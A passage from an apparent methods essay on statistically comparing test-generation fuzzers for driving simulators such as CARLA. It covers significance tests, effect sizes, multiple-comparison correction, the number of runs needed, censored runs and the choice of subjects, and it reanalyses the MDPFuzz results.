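A comparison should not treat the roughly 2,000 tests in each run as independent pieces of evidence. The five MDPFuzz runs contain about 9,500 tests with a yield of 15.2%, and the five random runs contain about 11,900 with a yield of 6.6%. If all these tests were independent, the difference in yield would be 20 times its standard error, far too large to attribute to chance.

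Tests within a guided search are not independent, because each new test is derived from earlier ones. If they were independent, MDPFuzz's yield would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is 6.4 points, so the 9,500 tests estimate the average yield about as precisely as 155 independent tests would. The difference in yield is only three times its standard error when that error is calculated from the runs.

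### The CARLA result worked through

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. For MDPFuzz this is 160.3/√5 = 71.7 crashes, and for random generation 7.1/√5 = 3.2. Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to vary by different amounts, divides the difference between the averages by their combined standard error:

t = (291 − 157) / √(71.7² + 3.2²) = 134 / 71.8 = 1.87.

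With about four degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.135, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in roughly one trial in seven. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 65 fewer crashes than random generation to 333 more.

The evidence is somewhat stronger for yield, where the same test gives t = 3.0 and p = 0.04. The number of tests MDPFuzz completed also varied by 33% between runs, which adds to the uncertainty about total crashes.

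### How the published comparison reached significance

Kang and colleagues nevertheless report that MDPFuzz found significantly more crashes than every other method. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs each run of one method with a run of the other, ranks the differences by size, and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of plus and minus signs, all equally likely if the methods perform equally well. The smallest possible two-sided p-value, which occurs if MDPFuzz wins all five pairs, is 2/32 = 0.0625, so five CARLA pairs cannot fall below the usual 0.05 threshold.

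| Runs per method | Lowest p-value, signed-rank test | Lowest p-value, Mann–Whitney test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

The paper does not explain how the runs were combined, but it gives a single ranking of the methods across all three tasks. The most likely explanation is that the test pooled five runs from each task into 15 pairs, which can give p-values as low as 0.00006.

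The walking robot has the most influence on the result of a pooled test of this kind. MDPFuzz led there by about 3,900 crashes on average, so the five differences from that task almost certainly take the top five ranks. They contribute 65 of the 120 available rank points, and significance at the 0.05 level requires 95. The ten pairs from CARLA and MountainCar then need to contribute only 30 of the remaining 55 points. Even if MDPFuzz were no better than random generation on either of those tasks, the ten pairs would reach 30 points by chance about 40% of the time, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

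The published ranking does not describe the CARLA results. It places G-Model significantly below random generation, but in CARLA G-Model found 20% more crashes.

MDPFuzz's lead on the walking robot is secure, since Welch's test on that task alone gives a p-value of about 0.001. For driving, the best single estimate is an 85% lead, but these five runs are also compatible with no lead in total crashes. A permutation test, one of the alternatives Klees and colleagues suggest, would combine the tasks more fairly. It would shuffle the method labels within each task and compare relative differences, so that tasks with thousands of crashes could not outweigh the others.

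### Measuring the size of a difference

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, so researchers also report an effect size. The Vargha–Delaney measure, written Â12, is the probability that a randomly chosen run of one method does better than a randomly chosen run of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means neither method tends to do better.

Suppose five random runs find 148, 153, 157, 161 and 166 crashes. The table compares these counts with two invented sets of search results, each with the same average and standard deviation as MDPFuzz's real results.

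| Crashes in five search runs | Average | Standard deviation | Pairings the search wins | Â12 | Mann–Whitney p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170, 190, 210, 330, 555 | 291 | 160 | 25 of 25 | 1.00 | 0.008 |
| 120, 140, 300, 420, 475 | 291 | 160 | 15 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Welch's test gives the same result for both sets because it uses only averages and standard deviations, whereas the Mann–Whitney test gives strong evidence of a difference for one set and almost none for the other. MDPFuzz's published figures fit either pattern, so its lead in CARLA may be more reliable than a p-value of 0.135 suggests. Kang and colleagues have released their data, so counting the pairings would show which pattern is closer.

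Effect-size labels such as "large" depend on the thresholds used. *We're Not Gonna Break It!* (2022) follows Vargha and Delaney's original scale, where an Â12 of about 0.56 is small, 0.64 medium and 0.71 large. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* uses a scale where an effect is large only from about 0.74, so a value of 0.72 is large on the first scale and medium on the second.

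A method can also have a high Â12 while finding only a few more failures. If every search run found 160 failures and every random run found 157, Â12 would be 1, but few developers would change their tools for three extra failures. Researchers should therefore report the ratio or difference of the averages as well.

### Correcting for several comparisons

At the 0.05 threshold, a comparison between two equally effective methods has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five such comparisons, all independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Comparing every pair among six methods takes 15 comparisons, which makes a false alarm even more likely.

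The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Kang and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. It sorts m p-values from lowest to highest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. The largest p-value that meets its limit counts as significant, and so do all smaller ones. With five comparisons, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05.

The next table applies Welch's test to the published CARLA averages, comparing each fuzzer's crash count with that of random generation.

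| Method | Difference in average crashes | t | p | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Model | +31 | 3.6 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −80 | −3.4 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| MDPFuzz | +134 | 1.9 | 0.135 | 0.03 |
| CureFuzz | −17 | −0.6 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| QDFuzz | +38 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

None of the five differences passes the significance threshold. G-Model's 20% lead over random generation is the best supported. MDPFuzz's lead is larger, at 85%, but its results varied much more between runs. The p-values are approximate because five runs are too few to check how the results are distributed.

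### How many runs are enough?

The answer depends on the size of the difference and the variation between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference D at the 0.05 level, each method needs about

n = 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) / D²

runs, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) works through a similar calculation for tests of AI agents. When scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, detecting an improvement of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent for an 80% chance and 15 for a 95% chance.

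The table applies the formula to failure counts. Variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of each method's own average.

| Variation, random generation | Variation, search | Runs per method, search finds twice as many | Runs per method, search finds 20% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4 (minimum for a Mann–Whitney test) | 5 |
| 30% | 30% | 4 | 44 |
| 4.5% | 55% (as in CARLA) | 10 | 86 |
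| 55% | 55% | 12 | 145 |
| 70% | 70% | 20 | 235 |

The smaller run counts are slightly too low because the formula treats the standard deviations as known. A tester should add one or two runs to each.

When crash counts vary as much between runs as MDPFuzz's do, five runs of each method are too few to reliably detect even a doubling. If MDPFuzz's true lead over random generation in CARLA equals the measured 134 crashes, a five-run trial would reach significance on Welch's test only about 30% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take 12 to 14 runs of each method, or roughly 300 machine-hours. Detecting a 20% lead with the same variation would take 86 runs of each, or 86 days on one machine.

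Schloegel and colleagues advise at least ten runs, and Klees and colleagues used 30 in their experiments. Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues (2021), in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*, tested such advice in 616 experiments on general software, using more than 280,000 processor-hours. AFL and Fairfuzz clearly outperformed AFLFast after ten runs, but all three fuzzers performed equally well after 30. They conclude that a tester with limited resources should choose more runs over longer ones.

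Some evidence suggests that five runs can be enough. In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026), cutting the number of runs from 20 to 5 hardly changed the scores of software fuzzers or the conclusions about which was better. This fits the formula if each fuzzer's results varied little from run to run compared with the differences between fuzzers. A tester cannot know in advance how much results will vary, but can estimate it roughly from a pilot of about five runs and then use the formula to calculate the size of the full trial.

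More runs cannot fully replace longer ones. Paaßen and colleagues found that runs shorter than eight hours could give misleading rankings on the programs they tested.

### Runs that find no failure

Suppose we run each of two methods five times, for 12 hours each time. A run that ends without a failure has no time to first failure. Statisticians call such a run censored, because we know only that its first failure would have come after the 12 hours.

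| | Hours to first failure | Average if unsuccessful runs are dropped | Average if they count as 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 2, 3, 5, none, none | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Method B | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Dropping the unsuccessful runs makes method A look almost twice as fast, although it found no failures in two out of five runs. Counting each unsuccessful run as 12 hours gives the restricted mean survival time, the average time without a failure within the first 12 hours. This is a legitimate measure, but it is not the average time to first failure, which could be much longer.

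A Kaplan–Meier curve can use all the runs even if they end at different times. It estimates the probability that a run has still found no failure after a given time. Suppose one of method A's unsuccessful runs stopped after four hours because the simulator crashed. That run still counts when the curve falls to 4/5 at two hours and to 3/5 at three. At five hours, only two runs are still going without a failure. One of them then finds a failure, so the curve falls by half, to 3/10.

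*Magma* (2020), a benchmark for software fuzzers, uses these curves for ten repeated runs. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) reports restricted means with confidence intervals and compares methods with a log-rank test, which checks whether two curves differ by more than chance would explain.

When most runs find nothing, a tester can compare how many runs succeeded. Paaßen and colleagues recommend Fisher's exact test for this, with the odds ratio as the effect size. If a search succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and random generation in 3 of 10, the odds ratio is (8/2)/(3/7) = 9.3, but the p-value is 0.07, so ten runs per method can be too few to detect even a large difference in success.

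Comparing methods by time to first failure also usually takes more runs than comparing them by failure count. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the standard deviation of the waiting time equals its mean. Detecting a twofold difference with a log-rank test then takes about 65 runs that find a failure, or 33 per method. These runs can be short, since each can stop at its first failure.

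### Choosing what to test

Repeated runs on one driving system measure how reliably a method works on that system. A hundred more CARLA runs would settle whether MDPFuzz beats random generation on Roach, but they would provide little evidence about Apollo or an industrial emergency braking system. A general claim about driving needs tests on several driving systems as well as enough runs.

The choice of subjects can change how tools rank. Paaßen and colleagues ranked fuzzers on 42 programs, then repeated the ranking on random selections of those programs. Some selections of 35 programs gave a substantially different order. Most driving trials use far fewer than 35 subjects.

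*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives an example of a broader design. It tests two driving systems, FrenetiX and Apollo, in two simulators and on six road networks. It uses ten repetitions and reports both significance tests and effect sizes. Schloegel and colleagues also relay a suggestion to split the subjects into a training set and a validation set. In a driving trial, developers would tune their search on some systems and maps and report results only from the others.

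The failure rate under random generation should be low enough to leave room for improvement but high enough for the baseline to produce some failures. The three agents Kang and colleagues chose had rates of 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2%. The table shows what different rates would mean for a trial with about 2,400 tests per run. The third column shows the variation that chance alone produces when tests are independent.

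| Failure rate | Failures per random run | Variation between random runs | Largest possible gain in yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,200 | 2% | 2 times |
| 5% | 120 | 9% | 20 times |
| 0.5% | 12 | 29% | 200 times |
| 0.01% | 0.24 | about 200% | 10,000 times |

Failure rates between about 0.5% and 10% suit a trial of this size. At 0.01%, nearly four random runs in five would find nothing, so a tester would need a larger budget or would have to compare how many runs find a failure. Testing only at the higher rates makes the comparison less realistic, however, because mature driving systems fail much less often in ordinary traffic.

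Random generation should draw from the same parameter ranges as the search, under the same validity rules and oracle. Humeniuk and colleagues used the same simulator, available actions, validity rules and budget of 4,000 tests for all their methods. Any starting scenarios should also be the same. Schloegel and colleagues examined the published files of one software fuzzer and found that its starting inputs already covered 814 branches of a program, compared with 218 for the inputs supplied to a competitor. The developers said that they had used the same inputs for all fuzzers in their evaluation but had not kept them, so nobody can check this claim.

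An ablation can hold even more constant. Schloegel and colleagues ran one on DARWIN, a fuzzer that uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose which kinds of mutation to apply. They replaced its choices with random ones that changed at regular intervals and found no significant difference in code coverage between the two versions.
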